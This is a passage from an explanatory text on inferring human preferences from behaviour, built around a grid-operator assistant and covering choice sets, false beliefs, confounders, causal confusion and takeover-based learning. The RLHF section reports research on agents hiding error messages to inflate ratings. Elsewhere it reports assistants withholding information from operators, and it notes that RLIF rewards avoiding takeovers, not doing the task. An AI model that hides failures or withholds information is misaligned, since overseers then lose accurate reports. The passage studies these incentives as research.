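The learner should stay at 0.5 however often this happens, but it becomes more confident with each reduction. If the operator cares most about cost and would have switched the substation had they seen the proposal, the learner has inferred the opposite preference.

### The wrong list of options

Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye. The shop also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

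To see which mistakes of this kind matter, they simulated people crossing four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. Each person took the best route on their own list of options. The learner, working from a different list, inferred how the person valued lava and extra steps, then planned its own route. The table shows the learner's *regret*, or how much worse its route was than the route of a learner with the correct list. A negative number means the wrong list helped.

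| Did the person have the best route? | How the learner's list differed from the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left some routes out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some routes | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added some routes | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to the learner's route. The large mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases. One of the 24 runs accounted for about half of the total regret.

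The first two rows are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. Take two lists from which the person would make the same choice. If the learner loses something by assuming list X when the person has list Y, it gains the same amount by assuming Y when the person has X, because the right and wrong answers have changed places. If both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. In a control room, the mistakes would mostly go in one direction, because the software would probably list every remedy the grid allows while the operator thinks of a few. The proof also doesn't apply if the operator would have chosen a remedy they didn't think of.

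The worst cases were the complete reversals mentioned earlier. One simulated person could choose between only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list of possible routes left out the worse one and included several that were shorter and had less lava. The person's route was therefore the longest on the list and had the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person preferred lava and longer routes.

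If the learner's list only adds routes to the ones the person saw, the learner usually won't get the person's preferences completely backwards, because the list still contains whatever the person rejected. But this only holds if the person had at least two options. The operator who saw only the generator reduction had one, and it was the worst option on the learner's list for an operator who cares about cost.

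A single overlooked route can mislead the learner. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end. The learner also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The best route the person considered was long and crossed lava, and the learner treated it as a deliberate choice over the lava-free one. The learner's regret was 0.666.

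### False beliefs

An operator may also consider every remedy but be wrong about what one of them does. Suppose the operator thinks switching substation 5 would overload a neighbouring line, which was true until the company reinforced that line last year. The operator reduces generator 2 instead, and the learner again infers a preference for a stable layout.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had the learner infer beliefs and preferences together. For every combination of the two, the learner calculates how likely a person with that combination would be to act as observed. The grid operator has four possible combinations, and we can give each a starting probability of 0.25. We assume that an operator with the false belief reduces the generator every time.

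| What the operator wants | Belief about switching | Chance of reducing the generator | Probability after one reduction | After ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable layout | Correct | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Stable layout | False | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Low cost | Correct | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Low cost | False | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

After one reduction, the probability that the operator cares most about layout is about 0.63 (0.29 + 0.33, before rounding), well below 0.88. It rises to 0.64 after the second reduction but falls to 0.56 by the tenth. An operator who knew that switching worked would occasionally do it, so the false belief becomes more likely as the unbroken run of reductions grows. An operator with that belief would be equally likely to make reductions whether they cared most about layout or cost, so further reductions can't show which one they care about.

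Suppose the operator switches the substation on the eleventh occasion. If their beliefs never changed, they must have known all along that switching worked and chosen the reduction ten times anyway, so the learner becomes almost certain that they care about layout. But if the operator had just heard about the reinforced line, the ten reductions are no evidence of their priorities, and the switch suggests that they care about cost. The same eleven log entries can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on when the operator learned about the line.

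Evans and colleagues tested their method on short walks to a restaurant. In one, the walker takes a long way round to a vegetarian cafe, passing a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or may have been avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route. Forty people wrote their own explanations, and the three most common types matched the three that the model rated highest. In another test, a walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. Because the walkers were fictional, there were no real preferences to check these answers against, so the results show only that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's.

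### Finding out what people believe

The training drills suggested earlier could also help separate beliefs from preferences. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used tasks with known goals to infer how people think the world responds to their actions. They use the Boltzmann-rational model, but score each action by the total value Q that the person expects from it:

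Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V is the value of the next situation, and E averages over the consequences the person expects, which may differ from the real ones. Since the reward R is known, the method can search for the expectations that best explain the person's actions. It then keeps those expectations fixed and infers what the person wants in new tasks.

One known task isn't enough to infer what an operator believes actions do. If the only drill is to relieve line 7, assuming the operator believes that every action relieves line 7 would explain any log perfectly. Reddy and colleagues therefore combine several tasks, and in some tests they also assume that the person's expectations resemble reality.

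In a small grid simulation, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards for a simulated person with false beliefs, while a learner that had first estimated those beliefs inferred the rewards accurately. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier. The players behaved as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the expectations that best fit their actions were those of a slower version of the game. The assistant used these expectations to work out where a player was trying to go, then chose the action that would take the spacecraft there. With its help, players crashed less and landed successfully significantly more often. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose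 from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held the belief. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified model because the full one is too demanding.

The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, which is unlikely for a new operator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning how to get it. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that none are possible in other cases.

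Laidlaw (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, proved that preferences can be easier to learn from yes-or-no decisions when the person is less certain of the outcome. Suppose an operator intervenes whenever the chance of an overload is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the risk of doing nothing balances the risk of intervening needlessly, so the operator must consider a missed overload four times as bad as a needless intervention. An operator who always knew what would happen would intervene only before real overloads, and the learner could not infer this trade-off from the log. But the learner has to know what probability the operator was working with. If the operator's forecast was 40% and the learner assumes it was 20%, the learner will get the trade-off wrong.

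### Raters who see only part of what happened

Explicit feedback has the same weakness, since people can only rate what they know about. In one early experiment, researchers used ratings from people watching video of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, but it got good ratings because it seemed to be grasping the ball when seen from the camera's angle.

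*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an AI agent is trained on such ratings, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In its main example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log, which the agent can keep error messages out of. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

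The same could happen with an assistant that operates part of the grid overnight. Suppose the rater scores a visible failed switching attempt at −5, no attempt at 0 and a hidden failure at −6. If the morning report doesn't mention switching, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, the expected score is 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding a failure therefore raises the assistant's score by 4.4, even though it makes the true result worse. It would lower the score only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than 83%.

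Lang and colleagues proved a general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the ratings favour a different policy from the one that is truly best, then compared with the best policy, the one they favour must do at least one of two things:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it gets a higher score while making raters overestimate it more.
- *Overjustification*: it makes raters underestimate it less, but at the expense of real performance.

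An agent that overjustifies is like a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In the software example, the agent fills the log with details the user doesn't want, because a sceptical rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing.

A learner can try to correct for this by modelling what the rater believed. In four small simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training with the correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs can leave the goal ambiguous. The ratings would be identical under any values of the form

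G̃ = G + G′ + c, where B · G′ = 0

A learner that knows how likely the rater thinks each course of events is, given what they see, can infer the true values of those courses only up to a constant and any change in value that averages out to zero under those beliefs (and that some reward function could produce). For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The ratings reflect only the average value of the two cases, so the learner might wrongly conclude that switching them off is excellent. When no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

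Evidence from experiments with people is less clear than the theory. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people but did not improve the models' answers or programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the experiments. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

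### Is asking safer than watching?

Asking is safer when the operator may have missed an option, because the form lists the options being compared. But an operator who wrongly believes that switching overloads another line will tick the generator on the form for the same reason they chose it on the panel.

Actions have an advantage over ratings when the assistant's report is misleading. A rater who reads that line 7 is safe may give a high score without seeing what happens next. An operator on shift will probably notice that the line is still heating up and act. This only helps if the problem becomes visible in time and the instruments don't also depend on the assistant.

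Relying on actions can also give an assistant a reason to hide information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied assistance games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. They proved that if the person picks whatever gives the best immediate result, the assistant may do best by withholding information to see how the person chooses without it. In a control room, this could mean hiding an available battery that every operator would use, because the choice between the remaining remedies would reveal whether the operator cares more about layout or cost. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences directly. The assistant may still withhold information to signal something it knows, or to make the choice easier for someone who makes more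 mistakes when given all the facts.

### Recording what the operator knew

The simplest improvement is to log what was on the operator's screen, including which proposals were visible without scrolling, which ones the operator opened and what the instruments showed. If the switching proposal was never visible, the learner can leave it out of the choice set. But an operator can also miss a visible proposal, as in the peanuts example. If the learner estimates from the log that there is a 95% chance the operator noticed the proposal, one generator reduction should raise the probability of the layout hypothesis to 0.84. If that chance is 50%, the probability should rise only to 0.63.

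Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a long list of options, since leaving out something the person rejected was part of the most harmful kind of mistake. But if the operator saw only one remedy, the long list causes the error. A learner could keep the long list and estimate how likely the operator was to consider each item. Checking every set of remedies the operator might have considered soon becomes impractical, because 20 remedies produce over a million sets. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) instead treats the options a person has chosen before as the ones they considered. That would work for routine overloads, but it would ignore a remedy that the operator knows well and always rejects, even though that rejection may be the best evidence of what they want.

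Variation in which remedies are available can also help separate what operators prefer from what they notice. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes a result by Manzini and Mariotti (2014) for people who pick the best option they notice, with a fixed chance of noticing each one. Suppose operators prefer switching but notice it only 60% of the time. They will switch 60% of the time whether or not the generator is available, but they will reduce the generator more often when substation 5 can't switch because it is in cooldown. That difference shows which remedy they prefer, and the frequencies show how often they notice each one. The method would fail if the chance of noticing a remedy depended on what else was on the panel, which is likely when several alerts arrive at once.

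The learner can also allow for several possible beliefs, as in the table with four combinations. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating a rating as feedback on what the person believed had happened. The robot hand's good ratings would then count in favour of grasping the ball, which is what the raters thought they saw. They prove that the learner's model of those beliefs can be broader than the true one, provided it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and the ratings still determine the answer. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but have not tested this.

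Finally, the assistant can ask the operator what they knew, rather than which remedy was better. For example, it could ask, "Did you consider switching substation 5, and what did you expect it to do?" The operator can answer in a few seconds at a quiet moment, but may misremember if much time has passed. The question is most useful after a long run of identical choices. If the operator knew that switching would work, ten generator reductions are strong evidence that they care about layout. If they didn't know, the assistant has learned nothing about their priorities, but it can tell them about the cheaper remedy.

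## What does a record of past decisions leave out?

Operators may also know things that the log doesn't contain. Suppose that whenever line 7 overloads, a colleague phones to say whether a repair crew is working at substation 5. A crew is there in half of all alerts. The operator reduces generator 2 if a crew is there and switches the substation if not. The log stores the state of the grid and the operator's action, but not the phone call.

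In this log, the operator switches in 50% of apparently identical situations, so a learner that imitates the log also switches half the time. Its choice doesn't depend on whether a crew is present, so it switches with a crew present in 25% of alerts (0.5 × 0.5), which the operator never did, and needlessly reduces the generator's output in another 25%. The learner matches the operator's switching rate but picks the wrong remedy half the time, and a longer log would not help because it would still omit the crew's presence.

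Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, two options a person picks equally often must be worth the same, so the learner would infer that the operator doesn't care which remedy to use. A learner that also uses the recorded results would do even worse. Every switch in the log went well, because the operator switched only when it was safe. If switching is also cheaper, the learner will switch at every alert, including the half with a crew present.

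### Hidden confounders

The crew is a *hidden confounder*, a factor that influenced both the operator's action and its result but is missing from the data. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a similar case with drone recordings of highway traffic. Drivers watch the tail light of the car in front, which a drone overhead can't see. In a simplified version, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a learner that copies the recorded behaviour perfectly earns 0.5 on average.

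Zhang and colleagues proved when copying can still work. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then delete the arrows that lead out of the action X. The learner can match the expert's performance if there is a set of recorded facts Z for which

(Y ⊥ X | Z) in the diagram without the arrows out of X

where Y is the result and ⊥ means "is independent of". In other words, among situations with the same Z, the action and the result have no connection other than the action's own effect. The learner should then copy how often the expert took each action for each value of Z. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee that any policy will match the expert. The data may still make it possible in some cases, for example when the log contains an intermediate step through which the action has its whole effect.

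In the control room, the condition fails because the crew affects both the operator's choice and the safety of switching. It would hold if the log included the crew, or if the missing fact affected only the choice. For example, if two remedies are equally good and the operator picks whichever the colleague on duty prefers, the learner can copy how often each was chosen without harm. But the designer has to know enough to draw the diagram, and a designer who doesn't know about the phone calls will leave them out.

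Extra information can also make imitation worse. In another driving simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the learner could see when a car to the left braked. That car responded partly to the tail light and partly to the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. A learner that used this braking as a cue let the weather influence its speed, unlike the driver it was imitating. The distance between its distribution of rewards and the driver's was 0.29, compared with 0.002 for a learner that ignored the braking.

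### Working around the missing fact

Later work moved from single decisions to longer tasks. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extended the condition to sequences of decisions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what the expert knew from noise that nobody saw:

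recorded action = π(s, u) + noise

Here π is the expert's policy, s is the recorded situation and u is what only the expert could see. In the paper's example, airline staff set ticket prices using knowledge of seasonal patterns and events that aren't in the data. Prices also change with operating costs, which fluctuate and which the staff don't know at the time. A learner should try to reconstruct what the staff knew and ignore the cost fluctuations.

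Shao and colleagues use earlier events to separate noise from the expert's intended action. They assume that noise from long enough ago is unrelated to the current noise, so older events help predict the current situation but not the current noise. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) applies the same idea to hidden influences that persist over several actions.

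Earlier events can also give clues about what the expert knew. Suppose the morning's log entries divide the alerts into two equal groups, with a crew present 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. A learner that copies the expert's switching rate within each group will switch with a crew present in 9% of alerts instead of 25%, which is still far too dangerous. Exact imitation is also impossible in the setting Shao and colleagues study, so they aim to get as close to the expert as the history allows.

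Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested imitation on simulated robots walking through mazes. In one maze, a hidden wind pushed the robot and disturbed its compass. During training, a gust could make the compass point east and the expert turn right, so an ordinary imitator learned to turn right whenever the compass pointed east. When the wind changed, the imitator walked into walls. Across the tasks, ordinary imitators almost never succeeded, while the paper's new methods reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

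Those methods used a causal diagram that showed which readings to ignore. The researchers could draw it correctly because they had created the hidden influences themselves. Even with the right inputs, behavioural cloning reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze but only 31% in a longer task with a humanoid robot, because small errors accumulated.

### Copying a by-product of the action

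A learner can also mistake an effect of the operator's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until somebody brakes. A second network with the same design, trained on images with the dashboard covered, drives well.

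*Causal confusion* occurs when a model bases its decisions on something that accompanied the operators' decisions but didn't cause them. This could easily happen in a control room if an operator has to open a control window before switching a substation. If the log stores which windows are open, an open window for substation 5 predicts almost perfectly that the operator will switch that substation. An assistant trained on that log would wait for the window to open before switching, but nobody would open it once the assistant acted alone.

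Testing the learner on held-out log entries doesn't reveal the problem, because the by-product accompanies the action there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V that compared two driving networks with the same design, one of which could also see where the car had recently been.

| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
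| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A network given more information predicted a driver's actions better but drove much worse than one given less. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the learner's input.

Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset the expert uses. The learner can ask the expert about situations where versions of the network using different subsets disagree most, or it can try those versions and compare their rewards. In a control room, engineers could show an operator the same overload in a simulator with the control window closed. If the operator would still switch, the open window is not the reason for switching.

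*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on learners that repeat the last action. An operator who acts once in an eight-hour shift does nothing in 479 of 480 minutes. A learner that always repeats "do nothing" matches the operator 99.8% of the time but never relieves an overload.

Researchers have proposed many fixes since then, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as an ongoing hazard. Driving systems that receive their own speed as an input learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some robots rely on the camera angle and ignore their instructions. According to the paper, nobody has shown that a fix for one of these cases works for another. The general remedy is to ask the expert what to do in situations the learner gets itself into, which is expensive. In the robot controller that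 the paper studies, copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

### Results that nobody saw

Even a log that recorded everything the operator knew would show the result only for the action the operator took. Engineers can simulate some of the alternatives on a power grid, but decisions about people usually have no such simulator.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied this problem in US bail decisions, where a judge either jails a defendant until trial or releases them. The decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, and an algorithm might help by predicting that. But the data include crimes only by defendants judges released. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether that would have been a mistake. The judge may also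 have noticed something in court that isn't in the file.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 60. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 80 and jail the 20 with the highest predicted risk. We can then count from the records how many of the remaining 60 committed crimes and compare that number with the figure for the strict judge's 60. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, and the strict judge's figure already reflects whatever that judge noticed in court. The comparison does assume that lenient judges are not much better than strict ones at using such information.

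In one simulation, the algorithm's decisions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may care about more than total crime, so Kleinberg and colleagues also checked violent crime and racial disparities, and found that both could fall at the same time. These are estimates from past cases, but they suggest that whatever extra information the judges had didn't make up for their errors. An imitator trained on the judges' decisions would have learned those errors too.

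A similar comparison is possible in a control room if a rota assigns operators to shifts regardless of expected difficulty. When one operator waits at alerts where most others intervene, the log shows what happens without an intervention. But if every operator always intervenes at a certain kind of alert, the log has no cases without an intervention to compare against.

### The dispute over sepsis treatment

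Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, repeatedly decide on fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and sometimes steroids. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for better treatment policies than the doctors' own. In 2023, *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reported that mortality in intensive care was lowest among patients whose steroid treatment matched the algorithm's suggestion, and that the algorithm's policy scored higher than the doctors' on past data.

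The mortality result could appear even if the treatment made no difference. For example, 100 milder and 100 more severe cases might look identical in the records but have death rates of 10% and 40%. Doctors at the bedside can tell them apart, and give the treatment the algorithm would suggest to 80 of the milder cases but only 40 of the severe ones. Of the 120 patients whose treatment matches the algorithm's suggestion, 24 die (20%). Of the other 80, 26 die (33%). The algorithm looks as if it would save lives because the matching patients were less ill on average.

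The policy's score comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from records of an old one. A common method gives each patient's record the weight

π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_doctors(a₁ | s₁) × π_new(a₂ | s₂) / π_doctors(a₂ | s₂) × …

with one fraction for each treatment decision. Records in which the doctors did what the new policy would do count for more, and the others count for less. One difficulty is that nobody knows the doctors' exact probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them.

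A terrible policy can also get a high score. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022) gives the example of never treating critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so nearly all of these patients' records get a weight close to zero. Those records contain most of the deaths, so the deaths almost disappear from the calculation. A grid assistant that never acted on severe overloads could score well for the same reason.

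Researchers have kept working on these policies but have become more careful about what they claim. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, acknowledged a "severe evaluation challenge" and proposed combining causes of death and treatment guidelines in the reward function. The May 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that these methods assume there are no hidden confounders, "which is rarely true". In August 2026, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* presented another steroid policy, but as a source of hypotheses rather than a rule for treatment. Its algorithm avoids overrating treatments that rarely appear in the data but doesn't correct for why doctors chose one treatment over another. The paper calls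 for prospective trials, which would provide much stronger evidence than another analysis of old records.

### A close match with a biased panel

When the results of past decisions are missing or hard to interpret, designers may instead test how closely the learner agrees with those decisions. St George's Hospital Medical School in London did this with a computer program for screening applicants. According to the editorial *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a member of staff wrote the program to save work and make selection more consistent. The staff member studied how colleagues chose whom to interview and adjusted the program to match. By 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

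The program reproduced the panel's discrimination. It inferred applicants' race from their surname and place of birth, and gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview for this reason. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted the commission's findings and changed its procedures.

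The high correlation was accurate, but it measured only how well the program reproduced the panel's decisions. Comparing the school with others would not have revealed the problem either, because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Many of the staff did not know what was in the program, although anyone who read it could have seen how it used names. A neural network trained on the same decisions might have learned the same rule without anyone writing it down.

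### Relying on experts where they agree

A learner can trust some of the experts' decisions without trusting all of them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using decisions on which experts agree to fill in missing outcomes. If doctors never order a test for a certain kind of patient, there are no test results to learn from, but the doctors' agreement may be evidence that those patients don't need the test.

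De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed this into a method and applied it to a US hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where workers decide which calls to investigate. The existing algorithm predicts whether a child will end up in foster care, but some children at risk need other help instead. The method trains a model on the workers' decisions where they agree and on the recorded outcomes elsewhere.

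Only one worker handles each call, so De-Arteaga and colleagues have to estimate agreement indirectly. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions and keep the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. But if one person handles most of the calls on a night shift, a high probability might reflect only that person's consistency. So they also calculate how much each prediction would change if a particular worker's decisions counted slightly more, and drop cases where the prediction depends on only a few workers. They found calls that workers consistently treated as high-risk but that the foster-care prediction missed, and their method identified such calls more precisely.

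The filter would also exclude the operator's decisions about substation 5, because they depend on an unrecorded phone call and can't be predicted from the log. But the learner would then rely on recorded outcomes, and every recorded switch went well. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their method neither worsens nor reduces this problem. The assistant would be safer leaving such alerts to the operator, since unpredictable choices suggest the operator may be using information missing from the log.

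The filter can miss a rare unrecorded fact. If a crew is at the substation in only 3% of alerts, operators switch in the other 97%, which counts as agreement under a 95% threshold. The assistant then learns to switch every time, including when people are working there. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that highly predictable decisions don't depend on unrecorded facts, but the threshold allows exceptions, and those may matter most in a control room.

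Experts can also agree and be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues used real patients' vital signs to simulate 20 experts deciding which emergency patients needed priority. Each score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on decisions | Combined by agreement |
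|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for some patients, guess for others | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method extracted useful knowledge even from experts whose decisions were a poor guide overall. It also still worked when only half the experts had a bias, or when they all had it but applied it inconsistently, because neither case produced enough agreement for the bias to pass the filter. When all the experts turned away every woman, the bias passed the filter and the combined model did much worse than one trained on outcomes alone.

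The decisions alone can't show whether experts agree because they are right. Operators might all avoid switching substation 5 because of a standing instruction, because they share the outdated belief that it would overload a neighbouring line, or because an AI assistant advised against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the experts' decisions change the model's treatment of different groups. In the simulation where every expert turned away every woman, the gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased cases. A large shift can be a sign of shared bias but doesn't prove it, since the experts may be correcting a real flaw in the outcome data.

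Engineers could make a similar check on the grid by looking for remedies that the assistant stops proposing once it learns from operators' decisions. If one of those remedies works well in the simulator, the engineers should ask the operators why they never use it. The operators may be acting on an outdated belief, or they may be accounting for a repair crew that the simulator doesn't include.

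## What does a takeover tell a robot, and what does its absence tell?

Suppose the company now lets the grid assistant carry out remedies instead of only proposing them, while the operator watches and can take over at any time. When line 7 overloads, the assistant starts to reduce generator 2. Three minutes later, the operator stops it and switches substation 5 instead. The log now contains the operator's correction, the time of the takeover, and the three minutes in which the operator let the assistant continue. Researchers have developed methods that learn from each of these, mostly for robots and cars.

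### Copying the correction

The most direct method treats the correction as a demonstration. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapts an older method, DAgger, which limits the build-up of errors described earlier by collecting an expert's actions in situations the learner's own actions led to. DAgger decides at random, at each step, whether the expert's or the learner's action takes effect, and a human driver may feel this as a lag in the controls. HG-DAgger ("human-gated") instead lets the driver decide when to take over and when to hand back. It records only the driver's actions during each takeover, adds them to the earlier data and trains the policy to imitate all of it.

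In simulated driving between parked cars, the method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning, with fewer collisions and road departures. But Kelly and colleagues warn against using it where people can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. The driver also sees more than the learner, so the corrections may depend on information missing from the log.

Another weakness is that a correction shows only how to get out of trouble. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

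### Penalising what came before

RLIF bases its reward on when a person takes over, without assuming that the correction was good. The robot's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then optimises for a policy that people rarely interrupt. In the grid example, the assistant would learn that continuing to reduce generator 2 was a mistake, but the reward would not favour substation 5 over any other remedy.

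Luo and colleagues tested the idea that people can often spot mistakes in a task they couldn't do well themselves. They used simulated supervisors whose skill at acting was separate from their judgement. A supervisor took over about 95% of the time when its own action seemed clearly better than the robot's, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The table shows the results for a simulated two-legged walker. The supervisor's own walking scored only about 20, where 100 is expert level.

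| How the supervisor decided when to take over | Walker's score after RLIF |
|---|---|
| Good judgement | 103 |
| Mediocre judgement | 67 |
| Poor judgement | 34 |
| At random | 19 |

HG-DAgger scored 12 with an equally unskilled supervisor. RLIF can therefore do far better than the person supervising it, but only if that person steps in at the right moments. Luo and colleagues also derived a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one:

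shortfall ≤ min(J, A) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here J is the shortfall of the policy the supervisor judges by, and A is the shortfall of the policy they act with. The supervisor tolerates actions up to δ worse than their standard, ε measures how often the learned policy departs from those two policies, and γ is the discount rate. The corresponding bound for DAgger has A in place of the minimum, so a supervisor's good judgement can't make up for their poor skill.

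The method also worked with a person supervising a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. In a second task, it learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

However, RLIF rewards the robot for avoiding takeovers, not for doing the task. An assistant that wasted wind power or wore out a switch would still get a perfect score if the operators on shift didn't notice.

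### When nobody steps in

HG-DAgger learns nothing from the periods when the robot is in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, treat them as a sign that the robot's actions were good enough. Their method learns a cost Q for each action and sets three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the person let pass
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last few actions before a takeover
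- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a in the correction and every alternative a′

B is an arbitrary threshold. The first condition assumes less than imitation would, because someone who lets a car drift slightly left of centre has accepted that position without preferring it.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car learning to take a sharp right turn without crashing.

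| Method | Steps driven by the person | Total steps | Jerkiness of the final driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from corrections and silence | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Learning from the periods without a takeover made the car drive much more smoothly, though it didn't help the car stop crashing sooner. Corrections are largely abrupt swerves, and a car that learns only from them will weave. Most of the examples of calm driving were in the periods without a takeover.

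The supervisor's tolerance also mattered. In simulation, a supervisor who stepped in at the slightest flaw kept the car out of situations it needed to learn from, while one who rarely stepped in gave it too little to learn from. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a consistent supervisor and that supervising requires alertness.

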